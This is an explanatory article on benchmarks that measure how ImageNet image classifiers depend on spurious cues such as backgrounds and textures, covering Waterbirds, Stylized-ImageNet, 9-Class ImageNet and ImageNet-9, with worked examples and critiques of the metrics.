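# Spurious correlation benchmarks built on ImageNet

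## ImageNet and spurious features

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Classifiers trained on it often recognise an object partly by something that appears with it, such as the water behind a duck or the feeder next to a hummingbird. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it comes from coincidence or a third cause, and machine-learning researchers apply the word loosely to cues of this kind. Since 2018, they have built several test sets from ImageNet to measure how much classifiers depend on such cues.

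### A million photographs and their labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's photographs were collected. ImageNet's builders took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. They entered the synonyms for each class into several image search engines, added words from the broader category (such as "whippet dog" for "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

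Most research uses a much smaller part of the full ImageNet collection. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people who say they trained a model "on ImageNet" typically mean the dataset from the 2012 edition of an annual competition. That dataset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The full collection is now usually called ImageNet-21k.

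Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled the images. Each worker saw the definition of one class and a batch of candidate images, and ticked those that contained an object of that class, however cluttered the scene. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers ticked it. The builders later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors.

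That error rate is low, but the workers were asked a narrow question. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label and never learned what the other classes were. They had new annotators go through 10,000 validation images. The annotators found objects from more than one class in 2,156 images, and in 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. Classifiers still gave the official label far more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform, which is also an ImageNet class. Classifiers probably exploit the pairing, since uniforms often appear in photographs labelled "pickelhaube" but pickelhaubes don't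 often appear in photographs labelled "military uniform".

### From photograph to class score

A classifier such as ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, passes a photograph through many layers of arithmetic and ends with 2,048 numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit in the last layer before the class scores, and researchers call it a neural feature. The network holds a weight for every pairing of a neural feature with a class. To score a class it multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

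score of class k = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (w₂₀₄₈ × a₂₀₄₈) + b

Here the a's are the activations for this photograph, and the w's and b belong to class k. The model then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose one neural feature responds to the red plastic of a feeder and another to long thin bills. If the first has activation 3 and weight 0.8 for "hummingbird", it adds 2.4 to the score. If the second has activation 2 and weight 0.9, it adds 1.8. Nobody can tell from the total alone that the feeder contributed more than the bird. Training doesn't penalise this either, because it adjusts the weights only to make the predicted labels match the given ones.

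### What test accuracy misses

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it, like the fingers in photographs of band aids. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use "correlated" for a feature that accompanies a class without being part of it, and "spurious" only if a classifier also picks it up as a sign of the class. This distinction matters because photographs alone cannot show how a classifier uses their contents. The paper calls a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class prediction on its own, with no object of that class in the picture.

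The usual test cannot find such a feature. Suppose a feeder appears in 90% of the hummingbird photographs in both the training and test sets. Classifier A outputs "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder, and only then. Classifier B ignores feeders and recognises the bird itself, but misses one bird in ten. Both classifiers would correctly label 90% of the hummingbird photographs in the test set.

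| Photographs | Classifier A (feeder only) | Classifier B (bird only) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary hummingbird photographs | 45 right (90%) | 45 right (90%) |
| 50 hummingbirds without a feeder | 0 right (0%) | 45 right (90%) |
| 50 feeders without a hummingbird | 50 false "hummingbird" answers | 0 false "hummingbird" answers |

The two classifiers tie on the ordinary test, shown in the first row. ImageNet's test set is of this kind because Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the validation and test photographs with the same search strategy as the training photographs. The organisers saw part of the problem early, and in 2011 they added a task in which the program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance rather than its context.

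Classifier A's behavior is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, so it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would use shape, but nothing in the training data favors it over the other two. Finding out which rule a network has learned requires testing it on out-of-distribution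 data, which differ systematically from the training set.

The reason a network settles on the shortcut is less certain. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points to a bias towards whatever is easiest to learn, though it adds that networks sometimes take a shortcut that isn't the easier option. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. An example of the first is that waterbirds spend more time on water, and an example of the second is a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Gathering more photographs by the same method would not remove either correlation.

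### Is it a fault to use context?

People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but they add that missing context harms people's answers much less than a network's. People and networks therefore differ in how much they rely on context, but this comparison doesn't establish how much reliance is too much.

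Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation bad. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the objections raised in 287 papers. They found 126 papers objecting that the correlation fails on new data, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it does harm, and 53 that a person would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 relied on causality, the textbook criterion. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, held by the angler who caught it. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer was presumably more interested in the angler. They conclude that relevance reflects the researcher's reading of the task and not a property of the image. *Navigating Shortcuts* similarly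 concedes that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's plumage the spurious one.

People use context too, which is a fair objection to a blanket rule against using backgrounds. The objection is much weaker against harmful spurious features. *Spawrious* (2023), a separate benchmark whose builders control the backgrounds, accepts that people use context, and it objects only when the feature alone is enough to trigger the prediction. For example, a picture of an empty feeder does not show a hummingbird on any of the four readings.

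A 1,000-class ImageNet classifier has no "none of these" option, and "bird feeder" is a class in ImageNet-21k but not in the 1,000-class set, so the classifier is certain to mislabel an image of an empty feeder. The reasonable criticism is that it predicts "hummingbird" with high confidence.

### Detection, measurement and mitigation

Papers on this subject address three tasks, often all in the same paper. Detection uses a classifier and its training data to identify a spurious feature, such as a bird feeder, without prior knowledge of the feature. Measurement quantifies how much a given classifier depends on a known feature. Mitigation changes the training or the model to reduce that dependence. A set of feeder photographs can show that a classifier relies on feeders, but not that a detection method would have found a feature nobody has thought of yet.

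Mitigation often requires that someone has already found the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that many correction methods need group labels, which record, for at least some of the images, whether the feature is present. Mitigation results also generalize poorly across benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published scores and found that the best method on one popular benchmark, Waterbirds, came second from last on another, NICO++.

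Singla and Feizi detect spurious features by inspecting the neural features of an adversarially robust model, whose training included inputs with small deliberate changes meant to fool it. They argue that asking people to list suspected features and then checking each one does not scale to 1,000 classes and misses whatever people fail to imagine. Altering an image step by step to raise the value of a single neural feature tends to produce something a person can name if the model is robust, but produces what looks like noise if the model is an ordinary one. Robust models are less accurate, however. The two robust ResNet-50s that Neuhaus and colleagues examined classify about 57% and 58% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 81% to 90% for the ordinary models in the same comparison. A feature found in a robust model therefore still needs to be checked on the models that people actually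 use.

Two further tools show where in an image a neural feature responds. A heatmap colours the regions that contributed most to an activation or a prediction. A mask marks which pixels belong to an object or feature, and a soft mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Heatmaps can mislead. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap highlights both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image makes clear that the neural feature responds to the wires.

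Some studies report a drop in accuracy, and others report the AUC ("area under the curve"). For example, 50 photographs of hummingbirds and 75 of empty feeders make 3,750 possible pairs with one photograph of each kind. If the classifier gives the hummingbird photograph the higher probability of "hummingbird" in 3,000 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.8. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance.

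Many comparisons also include CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class name, without any training on ImageNet's labels. If it fails on the same pictures as an ImageNet classifier, the ImageNet training set cannot be the whole explanation. (The contrast weakens once someone trains a CLIP model further on ImageNet.)

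### Why ImageNet and not Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the best-known artificial alternative. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a training set in which 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and validation and test sets in which each kind is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

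A rule that used only the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions and 0% on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, and it averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had therefore learned a good deal about birds but still relied heavily on the background.

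Waterbirds is very well suited to measuring and mitigating spurious correlations because its builders set the strength of the correlation and know the right answer. It is a poor test of detection because it has only two classes and one planted feature, which everyone who runs a method on it already knows to look for. Nobody planted ImageNet's spurious features, such as bird feeders. Its 1,000 classes contain an unknown number of them, and many existing classifiers were trained on it, so a discovery there concerns models in real use. However, no complete list of these features exists, so researchers can check whether a reported feature is real but cannot count the ones a method missed.

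### Changing the image or choosing another

A test for a spurious feature has to break the link between the feature and the object, and one way to do this is to change the image. Stylized-ImageNet alters texture, ImageNet-9 swaps backgrounds, ImageNet-W adds a watermark, Salient ImageNet adds noise to selected regions, and Hard ImageNet removes or moves the object. Because a model can be tested on the same photograph before and after the edit, any difference in its predictions comes from the edit. But the edit may have unintended effects. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that blanking out an object along its outline leaves its shape visible, and that covering it with a rectangle can also hide much of the scene.

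The other way is to choose different photographs. Spurious ImageNet collects real pictures that show the feature without the object, and other work compares real pictures of a class with and without the feature. This avoids editing artefacts, but two sets of real photographs differ in more than the feature, for instance in lighting, distance or object size. Someone also has to find the photographs, and if the builders search with a classifier, its mistakes influence which pictures end up in the test.

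## Texture and shape in Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which objects keep their outlines but take on the brushwork and colours of paintings. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, to train networks that could not depend on surface patterns such as fur. They also made a smaller set of test pictures, each with the shape of one class and the texture of another, to see whether a classifier relies on shape or texture.

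A BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), that classifies an image from small patches and cannot use how they are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, large enough to show fur but too small to show a cat, its top five predictions still included the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Results like this didn't fit a common account of CNNs, which held that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

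### Making the cue-conflict images

The test uses 16 categories: bears, birds, cats, dogs, elephants, cars, trucks, bicycles, boats, airplanes, bottles, chairs, clocks, keyboards, knives and ovens. For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of the object on a white background and three pictures of its texture. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no comparable surface, so its texture pictures showed many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

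Geirhos et al. first tested the networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings, where they did much worse than people. But ImageNet contains few such pictures, so the networks may have done worse because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which produces images closer to photographs.

Style transfer uses a trained network to redraw an object photograph with the texture of another picture. The network's activations for the photograph record what is where. For the texture picture, the method computes a Gram matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of the network's channels responds together over the whole image and so discards position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble the photograph's and its Gram matrix resembles the texture picture's. The paper's best-known example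 is a cat with the skin of an elephant.

There are 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture category. The score excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture categories are the same, since they contain no conflict.

Ten people viewed the cue-conflict images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second (the paper gives both 200 and 300 milliseconds), followed by visual noise, and the viewer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told the viewers that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories.

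### The shape-bias score

An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the category of the outline, and as a texture decision if it names the category of the surface. The score is:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture category for 620 and some other category for 400. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 22.5%, which excludes the 400 other answers.

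People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three classes. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when they were told to ignore shape and click on the texture.

The score is still used. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies the same formula, though it usually reports the median over the categories.

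### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet to find out whether the texture bias came from the network's design or its training images. They gave each photograph the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture then does not help identify the class, because any class can have any texture. They used a different, faster style-transfer technique from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by getting used to one technique.

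A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on standard ImageNet. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape, which suggests that much of the standard model's texture bias comes from its training data. Stylization also removed most of the local information that a BagNet can use. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. The full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet.

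The evidence for the second half of the paper's title, "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", is weaker. The network trained only on stylized pictures classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then on ImageNet again raised accuracy to 76.7%, but that network also had more training than the standard one, so the 0.6-point gain can't be attributed to shape alone.

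The robustness results are mixed too. The stylized-only network beat the standard one on nearly all the distortions in the paper's own tests, such as added noise. On ImageNet-C, a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, it did slightly worse, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7 (lower is better). The network trained on both stylized and ordinary pictures scored 69.3, so the large improvement came from mixing the two.

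### Texture clusters in 9-Class ImageNet

A mitigation method should help on real photographs as well as on artificial cue-conflict images. The usual check needs group labels, as in Waterbirds, but nobody has a list of all possible textures to base them on. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) used clustering to make substitute labels.

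Their test set, 9-Class ImageNet, merges 42 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and turtle. They computed a Gram matrix for each photograph from an early layer of a trained network, then used the k-means algorithm to sort the photographs into nine clusters with similar matrices. They measured accuracy for each combination of cluster and class with more than ten photographs, and they call the average of these accuracies the unbiased accuracy.

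For example, suppose 100 bird photographs fall in a cluster of watery pictures and 20 in a cluster of grassy ones. A model classifies 95 of the watery photographs and 12 of the grassy ones correctly. Its ordinary accuracy on birds is 107/120, or 89%. Its average accuracy over the two combinations is lower, (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5%, because the 20 grassy photographs count as much as the 100 watery ones.

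The paper's method, ReBias, trains a ResNet18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) alongside a BagNet18, and penalises the ResNet18 when its features depend statistically on the BagNet18's. Each BagNet18 feature covers a patch at most 43 pixels wide, so these features serve as a proxy for texture.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard training | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 |
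| ResNet18, stylized images added | 88.4% | 86.6% | 1.8 |
| ResNet18 with ReBias | 91.9% | 90.5% | 1.4 |
| BagNet18 | 67.7% | 65.9% | 1.8 |

Bahng and colleagues interpret the standard network's drop from 90.8% to 88.8% as a sign that it relies on texture. The last row makes that hard to accept, because BagNet18 can use little except local patterns, yet its drop is slightly smaller. A measure of texture reliance should clearly separate the two models. This one doesn't, possibly because it excludes the rarest combinations, those with ten or fewer photographs, where a texture-based model would do worst.

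The improvement from ReBias is also uncertain. Its unbiased accuracy is 1.7 points higher than the standard network's, but the standard error over three runs is also 1.7 points. On the four classes in which one texture cluster dominates, the standard network scored 90.6% and ReBias scored 94.8%. On the other five classes, the standard network scored 86.3% and ReBias scored 90.4%. ReBias therefore improved accuracy on both groups but did not narrow the gap between them.

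*RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproducibility study of the paper, points out that the method assumes all photographs in a cluster share one texture, which the paper does not conclusively show, and that the paper does not explain why it uses nine clusters.

Later mitigation papers adopted the benchmark. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) compares eight methods on it and reports the best results on the unbiased measure. In its table, the standard network and ReBias both have an ordinary accuracy of 94.0%. The original paper reported 90.8% for the standard network, so this baseline rose by 3.2 points, more than ReBias's original lead over it.

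The paper also trains a BagNet18 to estimate how closely each training photograph fits the texture bias. *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (2023) objects that methods that do this depend on the type of bias, since researchers choose BagNet18 because it fits texture. As with Waterbirds, such a comparison tests how well methods mitigate a bias, not whether they can detect it.

These papers also report accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies. ReBias raised this accuracy from 24.9% to 29.6%. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) found that ImageNet-A photographs resemble pure texture pictures more than ordinary ImageNet validation photographs do, which gives some support for treating ImageNet-A as a test of texture bias. But the set also contains other kinds of failure, such as a photograph of a bee at a hummingbird feeder that the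 network labels "hummingbird".

### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test measures the wrong thing. The test forces a network to choose between two cues, and the choice shows which cue is stronger in that picture but not how much the network relies on either.

A network can be measured as completely texture-biased even if it can recognise objects without their texture. For example, a network that can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur alone would still recognise the cat in an ordinary photograph with the fur smoothed away. But it can give only one answer for a cat with elephant skin, and if "elephant" always scores slightly higher than "cat" on such images, its shape bias is 0%.

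They also object to the images and to how people classified them. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture class covers more of the image than the shape class does. The transferred textures also include colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards choosing by shape.

The 2018 paper contains some evidence that the textured background inflated the networks' texture bias. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the bias was less pronounced. The experiment in which people tried to ignore shape doesn't address the point about icons, because it used the same response screen.

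Burgert and colleagues instead remove one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy survives. They chose 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories, mostly the ones a ResNet50 classified most confidently, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
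- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and leaves strong edges in place.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names, with an extra "not clear" button. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

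| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. The paper concludes that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the 28% without changing the architecture, and CLIP came closest to people. Of ImageNet's own classes, 88.0% also depended more on local shape than on texture.

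These numbers are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because the alterations differ in strength. The authors measured that the filter left about half of the texture in the pictures, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling therefore causes a larger loss partly because it removes more. The filter is still strong enough to reveal reliance on texture, since reducing texture caused substantial losses when the authors ran the same procedure on networks trained on aerial and satellite images.

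Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. To test their effect, the authors drew the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet50's relative accuracy to 0.540, while shuffling cut it to 0.069. The false edges therefore explain a good part of the loss, but far from all of it.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with *global* shape, and their textures could contain small shapes, such as one bottle among many. Burgert and colleagues count part-level contours as shape. An elephant's wrinkles or a row of bottle necks could therefore be texture under the 2018 definition and local shape under the 2025 one. In a comparison of only texture and global shape, the basic ResNet50 lost slightly more from the reduced texture (0.795) than from the disrupted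 outline (0.832), and people lost far less from either. The narrower claim that these networks depend on local detail much more than people do fits both sets of results.

### A third way of measuring

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both tests. They argue that the suppression method doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues. Most of their objections concern the cue-conflict images, many of which they found hard to recognise. People in their study agreed fairly well on the shape in a picture, but their agreement on the texture was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

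They also show that the score does not measure how much a network recognises. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels the network can choose from. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could answer with any class, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. When the same networks had a restricted set of answers for the same images, the figures rose to 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%.

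Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberry. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Its texture preference is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average texture and shape scores. For a ResNet-50 this was 0.49, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues say this agrees with the 2025 paper's conclusion that the network does not rely strongly on texture. But they chose the classes and images so that both cues would be about equally recognisable, which partly explains a value near one half. The set is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to measuring how strongly a single network relies on texture.

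One of those comparisons matters for detection methods that use adversarially robust models, such as Singla and Feizi's. Adversarial training appears to push a ResNet-50 strongly towards shape on cue-conflict images, but it has no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS. If the cue-conflict result were right, a robust model's neural features could mislead researchers about what an ordinary model uses.

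### Is texture a spurious feature?

By Singla and Feizi's definition, an elephant's skin is a core feature because it is part of the elephant. It also doesn't meet the definition of a harmful spurious feature. ResNet-50 assigned an 81.4% probability of "Indian elephant" to a close-up of elephant skin, which is a photograph of an elephant. Likewise, the picture of many bottles does contain bottles.

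Bahng and colleagues' own definitions have this problem. They call a cue a bias if changing it should leave the label unchanged, and they list a frog's shape and skin patterns among the cues essential for recognising it. Skin patterns are texture, which they treat as the bias to remove in the rest of the paper.

The better argument against relying on texture is that it can make a network fragile. Noise, rain and snow disturb fine surface detail before they disturb outlines, so a network that has learned only texture fails on images a person would still recognize. Texture is therefore a possible shortcut, and the remedy is to learn shape as well. Ignoring texture would be a mistake in some fields, such as sorting aerial photographs, where farmland and housing estates differ mainly in surface pattern.

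Some of what these papers call texture fits the definition of a spurious feature. One of the nine clusters in 9-Class ImageNet consists of watery pictures, mostly of turtles, fish and birds. The paper's example of texture bias is a network that recognises a swan by the water behind it. A Gram matrix computed over the whole photograph doesn't separate the swan's feathers from the lake, so the unbiased accuracy doesn't distinguish reliance on the object's surface from reliance on its background.

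## Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 separates an object from its background, which the texture tests don't do. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. If a network recognises a fish in water but not the same fish on a lawn, it is relying on the water. The team released the test pictures along with a public competition, the Backgrounds Challenge. Later studies have used the pictures to check whether a change in training makes networks depend less on backgrounds.

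### Making the pictures

The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. Each one merges ImageNet classes that share an ancestor in WordNet, from 16 classes for fish to 116 for dog, and together they cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xiao and colleagues merged classes because they needed photographs that already had a bounding box around the object, and ImageNet has too few of these to keep the original classes. They used only photographs with exactly one box and made the classes equal in size, which left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class.

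A box always contains some background too, so ImageNet-9 uses GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object's pixels from those around it, to find the object's outline. Photographs on which GrabCut failed were removed. The test set's cut-outs were also checked by hand, and those that kept much of the background or missed the object were thrown out. Hard ImageNet, a later test set, uses object masks drawn by people.

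They then made seven altered versions of the photographs:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with pieces of the background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black, cut along the outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a picture of the same class |
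| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in the list |

Only-BG-T covers the object with repeated copies of the largest strip of the photograph outside the object's bounding box. These tiled pictures also supply the backgrounds for the three mixed versions. "Noise or Signal" avoids filling the hole with a neural network, because the network might have learned, for example, that a gap in the middle of a flower usually contains an insect.

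### The background gap

The background gap (BG-gap) is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The table shows results for two ResNet-50s. One is an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The other was trained on only the nine classes, using IN-9L, a dataset about four times the size of ImageNet-9 that includes photographs without bounding boxes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on IN-9L |
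|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Mixed-Same controls for the damage done by cutting and pasting. The object may have rough edges or a fringe of its old background, and a network could fail for those reasons alone. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy drops 19.9 points from Original to Mixed-Rand. It drops 13.9 points from Original to Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the right class, so only the remaining 6.0 points, less than a third of the total, come from the change of background class.

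The control has a weakness because its classes are broad. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a penguin pasted into a forest counts as having a background of the same class. If a network fails on that picture because the ice is missing, the failure lowers its Mixed-Same score, and the background gap doesn't capture it. The gap therefore probably understates how much a network relies on backgrounds, at least if the network was trained with penguins and hummingbirds as separate classes.

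A network can also have a smaller gap because it does worse on Mixed-Same. This is true of the ImageNet classifier above, since the two networks do almost equally well on Mixed-Rand. It gains less from a helpful background but is hardly more accurate when the background is misleading.

### What a background gives away

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the versions without objects. These networks classified 42% to 49% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine classes. Backgrounds alone therefore contain a good deal of information about the class.

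Some of that information still comes from the object. A network trained only on object cut-outs against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. The ImageNet-9 paper attributes this to the covered rectangle, which shows how large the object was. No-FG reveals even more, because the hole has the object's shape. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 55.8% on No-FG and 34.0% on Only-BG-B, which supports Neuhaus and colleagues' warning about blanking out an object along its outline.

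Networks learn much of the background information through ordinary training. A ResNet-50 trained on the Original photographs scored 40.5% on the tiled backgrounds of Only-BG-T, compared with 50.3% for a network trained only on those backgrounds.

### Average and worst cases

*Noise or Signal* estimates that this network needs the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs. These are the photographs that the network classifies correctly in the original but incorrectly in the Mixed-Rand version. The estimate does not control for the effect of pasting the object onto a new background. The network scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so it lost 12.2 of the 32.4 points on Mixed-Same, where the new background still comes from the right class. More than a third of the 35% may therefore reflect damage from the editing.

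The paper reports that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one of the many backgrounds tried fools the network. Suppose someone tries an object on 1,000 backgrounds, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of fooling the network. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, even though a randomly chosen background would succeed only 0.2% of the time.

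Some real backgrounds fool a network much more often than others. The most effective insect background caused the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L to classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but few insect backgrounds came close. Replacing backgrounds from the correct class with random ones lowered the same network's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on average. This average is a better guide to everyday mistakes than the 87.5% figure, which matters if somebody can choose the background on purpose.

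People can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs, and the paper infers from this that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do. That is plausible, but the study did not test people on the altered pictures.

### Better networks, smaller gaps

Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to do better on every version, including the pictures with no object, and to have smaller background gaps. MobileNet-v3s, a small network with an ImageNet accuracy of 67.9%, scored 15.7% on the tiled backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6 points. ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 77.6%, scored 17.8% and had a gap of 6.0 points.

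These two trends can both hold if a better network uses both the background and the object more effectively, so that a misleading background changes its predictions less often. However, the gap is only loosely related to accuracy. EfficientNet-b0 is almost as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet (77.2%), but its gap is 11.9 points, nearly twice that of ResNet-50.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network may not have to give up accuracy to ignore backgrounds. In one of their experiments, training on Mixed-Rand removed the background gap almost completely, with 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. A network trained on Mixed-Same, whose backgrounds do match the class, scored only 75.0% on the same photographs, so about 11 points of the drop came from learning from pasted pictures and about 2 from removing the useful backgrounds.

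### Why do ImageNet classifiers have smaller gaps?

*Noise or Signal* tests two explanations for the difference between 6.0 and 14.3 points. One is that narrower classes force a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog can appear on the same lawn. To test this, the paper trains networks on photographs from 16 ImageNet classes in each of the nine groups, using between nine broad labels and 144 narrow ones. The narrowest labels reduced the gap by 2.3 points, to 13.3.

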